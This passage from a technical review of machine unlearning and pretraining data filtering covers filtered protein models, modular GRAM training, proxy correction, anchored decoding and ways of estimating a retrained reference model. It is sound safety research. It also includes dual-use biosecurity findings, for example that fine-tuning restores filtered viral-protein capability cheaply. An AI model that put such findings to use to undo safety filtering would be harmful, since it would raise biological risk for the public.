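Protein databases avoid some of the labelling problem because they usually record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues used these records to filter the training data of protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of amino-acid sequences. Such models can help design vaccines, but potentially also more dangerous viruses.

The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. All the models trained for the same number of steps on the same number of tokens. The filters were nested, the narrowest removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database) and the widest removing all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8% in total). So even with good labels, the researchers had to decide how similar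 a harmless protein could be to a viral one before they removed it.

In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the score was the ranking's correlation with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 when the models were trained without any viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231.

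The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, but both improved on viral proteins. If the same holds for hazardous text, a larger retrained model will perform better on the hazardous subject than a smaller one, even though it lags further behind its original model.

At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the viral correlation by 0.124 on average, but the effect varied widely between virus families. The correlation fell by 0.342 for the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the influenza family. Filtering generally lowered the correlation most for the families that the unfiltered models had learned best, so the unfiltered model had probably learned little about influenza. A claim to have removed influenza knowledge would be nearly meaningless for this pair of models, because the original already almost matches the filtered one.

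At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but the increase in loss on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. When a filter removed only some viral families, the models mostly kept their ability on the others. This suggests that proteins from one family don't teach a model much about another, which is encouraging for filtering. A model seems limited in what it can infer about the removed proteins from those that remain, though this may not be true of scientific prose, which explains general principles.

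Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost less than $80. Larger models cost more to restore because they had more performance to recover. Unlike Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models also needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover.

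Another fine-tuning experiment shows why both models must go through the same later stages. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on mutation data from non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and ended 0.091 ahead. Comparing the fine-tuned filtered model with an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned would have made the effect of filtering look much too small.

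The study has two main weaknesses as evidence about retrained models. Each model was trained with only one random seed, so retraining noise could account for some of the differences between sizes. Training was also shorter than for the published ESM-2 models, and the effect of filtering was still growing at the two largest sizes when training ended.

### Training with removable parameters

A developer who plans ahead can get something close to both models from one training run. Earlier work introduced gradient routing, which controls which parameters learn from which data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops this into a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds small modules to the network and updates them selectively during pretraining, so that each specialises in one subject, such as virology. The network has the virology capability when that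 module is on, and should behave like a model trained without virology papers when it is off.

One GRAM training run can support several combinations of permitted subjects. For five combinations, it took a fifth as much training as building a separate filtered model for each. The experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The reduced models stayed close to data-filtered ones as size increased.

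This is a convenient substitute for the retrained model. The two versions come from the same run, so they share their starting weights and data order, and retraining noise between them isn't a problem. Rathi and Radford note that gradient routing may also be more robust to bad labels. If training has already concentrated a subject in one module, what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject might end up there as well.

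But the reduced model isn't strictly a retrained model, because the forget set was part of the training run. If a module is active while the rest of the network learns from ordinary text, it can influence what the rest learns. Some hazardous text may also be mislabeled and update the shared parameters directly. Certified unlearning requires a reference algorithm that takes only the retain set as input, so a certificate measured against the reduced model would also need a proof that neither kind of leakage matters.

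Checking a model for leakage requires training an otherwise identical model on data with the subject filtered out, then comparing the two, including how quickly each relearns the subject. Developers can afford this at small sizes, where the GRAM results are good. At sizes where nobody can afford to train the second model, the developer would have to assume that leakage stays small.

The method also doesn't help with an ordinary model that has already been trained, because its hazardous knowledge isn't confined to a module. Training a new model with modules would cost about as much as training a filtered one.

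### Predicting a much larger filtered model

In all three scaling studies, which covered medicine, viral proteins and GRAM's dual-use subjects, larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the removed material, with only small losses elsewhere. Agreement across such different data makes it fairly likely that a filtered frontier model would also be well behind its original on the removed material. *Deep Ignorance* provides no evidence about this trend because all its models were the same size.

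It is much harder to say how far behind the frontier model would be. Suppose that the loss on the removed subject follows a power law for both kinds of model, with $L_b=aC^{-p}$ for unfiltered training and $L_f=bC^{-q}$ for filtered training. If filtered models improve more slowly, $q$ is smaller than $p$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown}=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/p} C_f^{\,1-q/p}.$$

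The slowdown therefore grows with compute at a rate that depends on the ratio of the two exponents. A small error in that ratio becomes a large error after a long extrapolation.

Rathi and Radford's largest run used about $4\times10^{20}$ operations. A frontier run of $10^{26}$ operations is 250,000 times as large. The table shows, under three assumptions, the size of the unfiltered run that would match a filtered frontier run's loss on the removed subject.

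| Assumption | Slowdown at $10^{26}$ operations | Matching unfiltered run |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, slowdown stays at 30 | 30 | $3\times10^{24}$ operations |
| Token removal, slowdown stays at 7,000 | 7,000 | $1.4\times10^{22}$ operations |
| Token removal, slowdown grows as the square root of compute | 3.5 million | $3\times10^{19}$ operations |

The second and third rows differ by a factor of 500, and a developer with only the small models would have trouble choosing between them. The 7,000-fold slowdown in the second row is also less reassuring than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model took about $3\times10^{22}$ operations to train, only about twice as many as the matching run in that row, and it scored 43% on the multiple-choice biothreat questions. If the slowdown carried over to that subject, the frontier model could contain nearly as much knowledge about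 biological threats as a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data.

The power law could also stop holding. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become less effective again at some point, because a sufficiently capable model could learn from the few hazardous passages that slip through. The same might happen if larger models are better at combining facts from permitted text. Labelling is also harder for a developer at the frontier, because Rathi and Radford labelled text with models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a frontier developer has no such model.

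The trends can support a rough prediction, but not one precise enough for a removal claim. In the four-answer example, the claim depends on whether the retrained model gives the harmful answer 5% of the time or 15%, and a curve fitted to average loss can't show which. A developer could at least measure the error by fitting the trend to small filtered twins, predicting the answers of a larger one, and then training that larger twin to check. Small twins may be more useful for estimating how filtering changes the answers to particular questions, so that the developer can apply the same change to the large model's outputs.

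### What developers have published

Several large developers filter their pretraining data but have published little about it. O'Brien and colleagues list statements from 2025 by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and find that none gives precise details of what the developer filtered, how much it removed or how it judged the result. Without them, an outsider can't tell what data the filter left as the retain set, and so can't say what the released model is a retrained version of.

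Researchers connected to the companies have been more open about experiments. Rathi, who lists Anthropic among his affiliations, described the token filter in detail with Radford. Another group at Anthropic published a study of pretraining filters in 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites that study and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering can greatly reduce knowledge of biological risks. These experiments show that a company could build filtered twins of modest size, but not what went into its commercial models.

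According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. The developers of the protein model ESM3 removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for its open version. They reported that this substantially weakened its predictions for viral proteins but had little effect on those for other proteins.

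Usually the missing reference is the hazard-free retrained model, but when a developer releases only a filtered model, the unfiltered original is missing instead. Another group fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes its developers had excluded from training, and this improved some of its dual-use capabilities. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost capability the fine-tuning restored.

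## Estimating the retrained model without training it

A developer who can't afford to retrain a large model without the hazardous data may be able to afford to train two small models, one with that data and one without. The difference between the small models' answers indicates the effect of the hazardous data, and the developer can apply that difference to the large model's answers. Other methods estimate the retrained model's answers from hundreds of models trained on parts of the data, from data the original model wasn't trained on, or from similar data when the training set is no longer available. Most tests so far have used image classifiers, so there is little evidence that these methods work on large language models.

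### Correcting the original with two proxies

A proxy is a smaller or simpler model that helps to estimate how the retrained model would differ from the original. Proxy correction starts from three sets of answer probabilities for the same prompt: the original model's ($O$), those of a proxy trained with the hazardous data ($\hat P$), and those of a proxy trained without them ($\hat P_R$). It multiplies the original's probability for each answer by the ratio of the two proxies' probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to one:

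$$U_\eta(a)=\frac{O(a)}{Z(\eta)}\left(\frac{\hat P_R(a)}{\hat P(a)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Here $Z(\eta)$ is the sum used for rescaling, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. In code, the correction adds $\eta$ times the difference between the proxies' log-probabilities to the original model's logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities.

The table applies the correction to the four-answer example with $\eta=1$. The proxies' numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.

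| Kind of answer | Original | Proxy with the data | Proxy without the data | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Plausible but wrong | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Refusal or "don't know" | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the correct answer, 0.60 × 0.05/0.40 is 0.075. The four products sum to 0.699, so the normalized probability is 0.075/0.699, or about 0.11. The total variation distance from the retrained model falls from 0.55 to about 0.11.

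On this question the developer could have used the proxy trained without the data directly, since it is only 0.04 from the retrained model. But a small model would answer most ordinary questions worse than the original does. Where the two proxies agree, their ratio is one, so the corrected model answers exactly as the original would, as a preservation claim requires.

The result depends a good deal on the scale:

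| Scale $\eta$ | Probability of the correct answer | Total variation from the retrained model | KL(retrained ‖ corrected), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

These proxies differ less than the two large models do, so a scale above 1 works best. A developer without the retrained model can't fill in the last two columns and has to choose the scale another way.

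### A bound on the corrected model's error

Dine and Furon choose the scale using an identity that follows from writing out the logarithm of $U_\eta$. With $R$ for the retrained model's answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\|U_\eta)=\mathrm{KL}(R\|O)+\ln Z(\eta)+\eta\big[\mathrm{KL}(R\|\hat P_R)-\mathrm{KL}(R\|\hat P)\big].$$

The first term is the original's divergence from the retrained model. The second doesn't involve $R$, so the developer can compute it. It is a convex function of $\eta$ that starts at zero. If it falls at first, it stays negative until it returns to zero at a single value, $\eta_{\max}$. The last term is negative if the proxy without the data is closer to the retrained model than the proxy with the data is. In that case, no scale up to $\eta_{\max}$ can take the model further from the retrained model than the original was. At $\eta=1$ in the example, the identity gives 0.7501 −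 0.3576 − 0.3569 = 0.0356 nats.

(Strictly, $R$ in their theorems is the true distribution of labels in the retained data, which a retrained network only approximates.)

The theorem gives a weak guarantee, that the corrected model is no further from the retrained model than the original is. Suppose the proxies are too small to learn much about pathogens, so that training on the hazardous papers raises their probability of the correct answer from 5% to only 6%, with the extra 1% taken from plausible wrong answers. At $\eta=1$, the correction lowers the original model's probability of the correct answer only from 60% to 55%. For this prompt alone, $\eta_{\max}$ is about 85, and at that scale the corrected model gives the correct answer about once in ten million tries. Its divergence from the retrained model is then 0.62 nats, compared with 0.75 for the original. The theorem holds at both scales,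 but neither corrected model is a good estimate of the retrained one.

Small proxy models will probably understate what removing hazardous data would do to a large model, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in the scaling studies of filtered training. Scaling up the estimated effect can compensate on average, but the right scaling factor for one question may be wrong for another.

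The condition on the proxies can also fail. Dine and Furon used a retrained classifier to estimate it and found that it failed in many runs when they fitted the proxies to too little data or to noisy features. On ResNet-18, a standard image network, it sometimes failed even when they hadn't deliberately degraded the proxies. A developer with no retrained model can check only part of the condition, by testing whether the proxy without the data predicts held-out retained examples at least as well as the other proxy. If it doesn't, the method sets $\eta$ to zero and leaves the model unchanged. The check let through few cases where the condition failed, but it rejected a larger number where the condition held.

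Dine and Furon consider the unchecked part minor because the forget set is usually a small share of the data. That is reasonable for an average over all inputs, but the check leaves out the rare hazardous prompts that the removal claim is about.

A second theorem holds without the condition. If $\eta_{\max}$ is at least 1, it bounds the error at $\eta=1$ by the original's training error, a small remainder, and the difference between the two proxies' errors. Two crude proxies can therefore give a good correction if their errors are similar. This is a good reason to build both with the same architecture and training procedure, rather than combine a careful model of the retained data with whatever other model is available.

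### Results on classifiers, and versions for language models

In their experiments, Dine and Furon used bell curves as proxies instead of neural networks. They fitted the curves to features that an image network had extracted, with separate centres for the forgotten and retained images in each class. Removing the forgotten images' curves gives the proxy without that data, so one quick fit produces both proxies.

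In one test, a classifier sorted small photographs into vehicles and animals, and the forget set was all the airplane photographs. Each unlearning method could use up to about 10% of the time needed for retraining. The retrained model ranked first by divergence.

| Model | Airplanes classed as vehicles | KL divergence from the retrained model on airplanes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 5.0 |
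| Proxy correction (best version) | 61.9% | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 95.7% | 2.7 |
| SCRUB | 4.1% | 29 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 2,400 |
| Retrained | 59.1% | 0.010 (between two retrained models) |

Proxy correction did far better than the other methods here, although its divergence is still 48 times the retraining noise. The retrained classifier had no airplanes in its training data and still classed 59% of airplanes as vehicles. An unlearning method that reduced this figure to zero would remove more than retraining does.

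Dine and Furon also show that three existing methods for language models have the same mathematical form. ULD trains a small assistant on the forget set and subtracts its logits from the original model's. UCD uses two auxiliary models, one trained on the forget set and one on the retain set. T3 combines a classifier's scores with a flatter answer distribution. In ULD, the proxy without the data is effectively a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, so it contains no information about how a retrained model would answer. The bound can apply to all three methods, but Dine and Furon ran no experiments on language models. They also treat each next token as a separate prediction, and because the method rescales at every token, the result for a whole answer can differ from the one in the four-answer table.

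Proxy correction can run on top of the original model without changing its weights, but then anyone who has the weights can switch it off. Dine and Furon also train the original model to imitate the corrected outputs. This step may not remove the knowledge either, because in the English and Korean experiment described earlier, even a model trained to imitate a real retrained model relearned faster than the retrained model did.

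### Staying close to a small clean model

Another use for a small model trained without the unwanted data is as a reference in its own right. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do this to stop language models from reciting copyrighted books. At each token, their method finds the distribution closest to the strong model's among those within a KL budget of the clean model's. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two:

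$$U(a)\propto \text{clean}(a)^{1-w}\,\text{strong}(a)^{w},$$

where $w$ is the largest weight on the strong model, up to 1, that the budget allows. If we treat each whole answer as one token, use the small clean proxy from the example and allow 0.1 nats, then $w$ is about 0.40 and the combined model gives the harmful answer 17% of the time.

To make better use of its budget, the method carries forward whatever is left over from tokens on which the models agree. It also starts with a debt if the strong model assigns much higher probability to parts of the prompt than the clean model does, which suggests memorised text. This debt keeps the method close to the clean model for the first few tokens.

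He and colleagues tested six pairs of models. For one pair, they trained a clean model with 1.8 billion parameters on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text and combined it with Llama 3.1 70B. Among the settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models on excerpts from 16 novels, the best produced biographies in which web searches supported 53% of the claims, compared with 9% for the clean model alone. Running both models took about 1.1 times as long as running the large one.

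These results are good for a model that needed no retraining. The formal guarantee, a version of near access-freeness that uses KL divergence, is less useful for hazardous knowledge. The budgets ranged from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, or from 20 to 4,000 nats in total. If reciting a passage takes 50 tokens, each of which the clean model would produce 5% of the time, the clean model's chance of reciting it is about $e^{-150}$. A total budget of 20 nats then limits the combined model to reciting it about 14% of the time. But a dangerous answer might be a single word. If the clean model gives that word 5% of the time, 3 nats are enough to make it certain, so even the smallest budget doesn't limit how often the combined model gives it.

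A developer would also need a clean model trained without hazardous text. Using only openly licensed text doesn't ensure this, because it can include papers on pathogens. Even with a small model trained on well-filtered data, the guarantee measures distance from that model, which may know much less than a large retrained model would.

### Predicting from many partial models

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's output. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*, use it to predict the retrained model's outputs. As Dine and Furon describe the method, it has four steps:

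1. Train many models, each on a random half of the training data.
2. For a given input $x$, fit a linear formula that predicts each model's logits from the examples in its half: $\ell_S(x)\approx\beta_0(x)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i(x)$.
3. Subtract the forget set's total contribution, $\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$, from the original model's logits.
4. Fine-tune the original to match the result.

The third step is a proxy correction at $\eta=1$. The two proxies are the formula's predictions for the full data and for the retain set.

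Georgiev and colleagues score the result with what they call the KL divergence of margins. An input's margin is the correct class's logit minus a combined score for all the other classes. They measure it in many unlearned models and many retrained ones, then compute the KL divergence between the two sets of margins for each input. Unlike a comparison with a single retrained model, this accounts for retraining noise. However, the margin depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so a model that answers the hazardous question correctly 5% of the time and otherwise produces gibberish would have the same margin as the retrained model in the four-answer example.

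Random halves work poorly when the forget set is a whole subject. Dine and Furon trained 1,000 models on random halves and tried to unlearn the airplanes. Unlearning reduced the share of airplanes classified as vehicles only from 99.4% to 98.8%, while the retrained model classified 51.6% as vehicles. This is probably because the linear formula had to extrapolate far beyond anything it was fitted to. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes, so a random half contains about 2,500, typically give or take 35, and none of the 1,000 models was trained on close to zero.

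When Dine and Furon instead included or excluded each subclass as a whole, 200 models were enough. The corrected classifier recognised 48.6% of the airplanes, and its divergence from the retrained model on those images fell from 5.46 nats to 0.13. They then made the estimates worse by stopping the 200 models' training early. The classifier still recognised 94.3% of the airplanes at $\eta=1$, but only 54.7% at $\eta_{\max} \approx 2.4$. A larger scale can therefore compensate for weak proxies, at least when the forget set is this distinctive.

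Using attribution on a pretraining corpus requires knowing which documents belong to the hazardous subject, so that some of the training subsets leave them all out. It also takes a prohibitive amount of compute. At the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, 200 training runs would take about 3 million GPU-hours. Training a single filtered model would take 1/200 of that and produce the retrained model itself instead of an estimate. Attribution makes more sense for privacy, where the same set of models can serve thousands of separate deletion requests. A developer with one subject to remove might use it at a very small scale to find out which groups of documents matter most.

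### Using material the original never saw

Another approach requires no extra training. The forgotten examples would be new to a retrained model, so the original model's behaviour on examples that are new to it might indicate how the retrained model would treat the forgotten ones.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) turns this idea into REGUN, a training method for image classifiers. REGUN uses labelled images held out from the original's training. For each batch of images to be forgotten, it picks held-out images with the same mix of classes, runs them through a frozen copy of the original and averages the predictions. It then trains the model to output this average for the images to be forgotten, while ordinary training on the retain set keeps the model accurate.

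They tested it on networks with about 11 and 28 million parameters, forgetting a random 1%, 10% or 50% of the images. In the 10% test on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows:

| | Original | REGUN | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten images | 100% | 96.7% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy on test images | 94.3% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Membership attack score (50% is chance) | 59.5% | 51.0% | 50.2% |

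The membership attack tries to tell forgotten images from ones the model never saw, and REGUN made it nearly useless. REGUN lowered test accuracy by about three points more than retraining did. Averaged over several measures, REGUN came closest to the retrained model in most of the main settings, though other methods were often nearly as close.

The averaged target is odd, however, because every forgotten image in a batch gets the same one. If a batch contains all ten classes in equal numbers, the target is roughly 10% for each class, whereas a retrained model would usually be confident about an unseen picture of a ship. REGUN still classifies most forgotten images correctly, presumably because training on the retain set counteracts the target.

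A bigger problem for hazardous knowledge is that the reference comes from the original model. This does little harm when the forget set is a random sample, because the retain set has many similar images and the original model treats new images much as a retrained model would. But if the forget set is everything about a dangerous subject, the held-out material would be new papers on that subject, and the original model could answer questions about those too. If it answered half of them correctly, REGUN would set the target at 50%, even if a model trained without the subject would score only 5%. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the method suits untraining rather than unlearning.

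The knowledge test that Yang and Yeung used avoids part of this problem because its never-learned probes are invented facts that nobody could know. In a final check on held-out phrasings, the test correctly identified the original model as having the knowledge in all 45 of their small-scale experiments, and the retrained model as lacking it in 44. For invented facts, this method takes little compute and is a fairly reliable stand-in for measuring the retrained model's lack of knowledge. Real science has no obvious equivalent, because an invented fact about a pathogen may be harder to guess than a true one that fits with the rest of biology.

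### Using surrogate data

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights without the training corpus, so they can't train a proxy on the retain set or attribute outputs to training examples. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses this situation for certificates that use $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Its method replaces the missing training data with a surrogate dataset with similar statistical properties, uses the surrogate to compute the unlearning update, and adds noise to hide the remaining difference from retraining. The certificate requires more noise the less the surrogate resembles the real data.

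The guarantee assumes that the user knows the exact statistical distance between the surrogate and the missing data. In practice, the user has to estimate it without seeing one of the two datasets, and a low estimate leads to too little noise. The paper acknowledges that approximating the distance may weaken the guarantee. Its experiments used synthetic and real datasets, but a web-scale corpus would be a much harder case, and the noise would probably ruin the model anyway, as it does with other certified methods at that size.

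A surrogate can also match the real corpus closely overall but lack, for example, the lecture notes from which a model could infer a dangerous fact. An estimate based on that surrogate would approximate the wrong retrained model.

### When the retrained model can infer the answer

Knowledge that a model can infer from the retain set limits every method that tries to find the right level of forgetting without the retrained model. Proxies trained on the retain set capture some of this knowledge, but small models may miss inferences that a large one would make. Never-learned probes capture none of it, because the retain set contains nothing relevant to them.

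Yang and Yeung state the limit as a theorem. Someone has a set of candidate unlearned models and wants to choose one that is close to the retrained model. Let $\tau^*$ be the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts. An acceptable candidate must be within a set distance of the retrained model and have a loss of at least $\tau^*$ on those facts. The chooser can't see the retrained model, but does have the following, which we can call $X$:

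- each candidate's loss on the forgotten facts
- the original model's losses on never-learned probes
- each candidate's round-trip residual, which is how far the candidate ends up from the original on other text after relearning the forgotten facts.

Under two assumptions, a rule that always chooses an acceptable candidate exists if and only if $X$ determines $\tau^*$.

To prove this, first suppose that $X$ determines $\tau^*$. The rule can then discard every candidate whose loss is below $\tau^*$ and choose the remaining one with the smallest residual. By one assumption, this candidate will be close enough to the retrained model. For the other direction, suppose that two situations have the same $X$ but different values of $\tau^*$. Any rule must choose the same candidate in both. By the other assumption, no candidate is acceptable in both, so the rule must fail in at least one.

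The four-answer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model gives the harmful answer 60% of the time, whichever of two corpora it was trained on. In the first corpus, no permitted text bears on the question, and the retrained model gives the answer 1% of the time, so its loss on that answer is 4.6 nats. In the second, a standard virology textbook implies the answer, and the retrained model gives it 30% of the time, for a loss of 1.2 nats. The developer has two candidates, one matching each retrained model, and can't tell which is right if all the observable quantities are the same. Choosing the 1% candidate is safer in either case, but with the second corpus it removes more than retraining would have.

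Both assumptions are strong, as Yang and Yeung say. Under the second, no candidate is acceptable in both situations. That is plausible for losses of 4.6 and 1.2 nats, but two retrained models at 1.2 and 1.3 nats could easily share an acceptable candidate. The first assumption relies on the round-trip residual, and even the retrained model usually failed their original test based on that residual. The theorem also applies only to someone who has no information beyond these quantities. Someone with access to the weights or the training procedure might do better.

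So the theorem is mostly a precise way of saying that you can't aim at a level you have no means of finding. Its practical value is in showing what a substitute for the retrained model has to get right. Never-learned probes are enough if the retrained model would find the forgotten facts as hard as completely new ones. (As printed, this condition equates the original model's losses on the forgotten facts with its losses on the probes. That can't be what they mean, since the original has learned the first group and not the second.)

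### The TOFU case

The condition held well enough for Yang and Yeung's nonsense facts but not for TOFU. On TOFU, the retrained Phi-1.5 had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on never-learned probe questions. No reasonable candidate could reach 8, so the probe test rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. A developer who trusted the probes would have kept trying to remove knowledge that a perfect unlearning method would leave in place.

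Yang and Yeung say this happens because TOFU's answers can be inferred from their style. Retrained models learn from the retained questions how such answers usually go, so they can predict much of the wording even though they mostly get the facts wrong.

The choice of probes may be part of the problem. The original model was never trained on newly invented authors, just as a retrained model was never trained on the forgotten ones. If the probes were about new authors and closely matched TOFU's style, the original's loss on them should be similar to the retrained model's loss on the forgotten authors. A gap of 6 nats or more suggests that the probes were harder for other reasons, such as different wording. Better-matched probes might have worked on TOFU, but they wouldn't help with a hazardous fact that the retain set implies.

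### Estimating how much a model can infer

Yang and Yeung also tested a way to detect inferable facts in advance. The quantity of interest is how much worse the retrained model is than the original on the forgotten facts:

$$G=\text{loss}_{\text{retrained}}(F)-\text{loss}_{\text{original}}(F).$$

In the four-answer example, this is $\ln(0.60/0.05)$, or about 2.5 nats for the correct answer. If $G$ is near zero, the retain set reveals the fact, so retraining would barely reduce the model's knowledge of it.

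To estimate $G$ without the retrained model, they go back to the base model from before the facts were added, put the supporting evidence for each fact in its prompt, and measure its loss on the fact:

$$\hat G=\text{loss}_{\text{base}}(F\mid\text{evidence})-\text{loss}_{\text{original}}(F).$$

If the base model can work out the answer from the evidence, a model trained on that evidence might be able to as well. A test of this idea used invented facts that a model could work out from retained ones through a chain of aliases. The share of supporting links in the retain set varied over five levels, with five random seeds each, and a model was retrained every time for comparison. The estimate ranked the cases in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 and an average error of 1.7 nats.

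The error is too large for setting a removal target, even though the correlation is impressive. An error of 1.7 nats is a factor of about 5.5 in probability, so if the retrained model would give the harmful answer 5% of the time, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.9% to 27%. Yang and Yeung use the estimate only to tell inferable facts from the rest, and report that it didn't predict how well their method would choose among candidates within either group.

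The estimate would be harder to use on a pretraining corpus because there is no base model from before the hazardous knowledge, so the developer would need a small model trained on filtered data in its place. Someone would also have to find the permitted passages that together imply the answer, which takes an expert and could itself be hazardous. A model may also combine facts in its prompt more easily than facts that were far apart in its training data, in which case the test would overstate what a retrained model could infer.

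A developer could run a rough version of the test before any unlearning starts, by giving a filtered model ordinary textbook passages and asking it the hazardous questions. If it answers many of them correctly, a model retrained without the hazardous papers might too, so the developer shouldn't rely on matching that retrained model to make the product safe.
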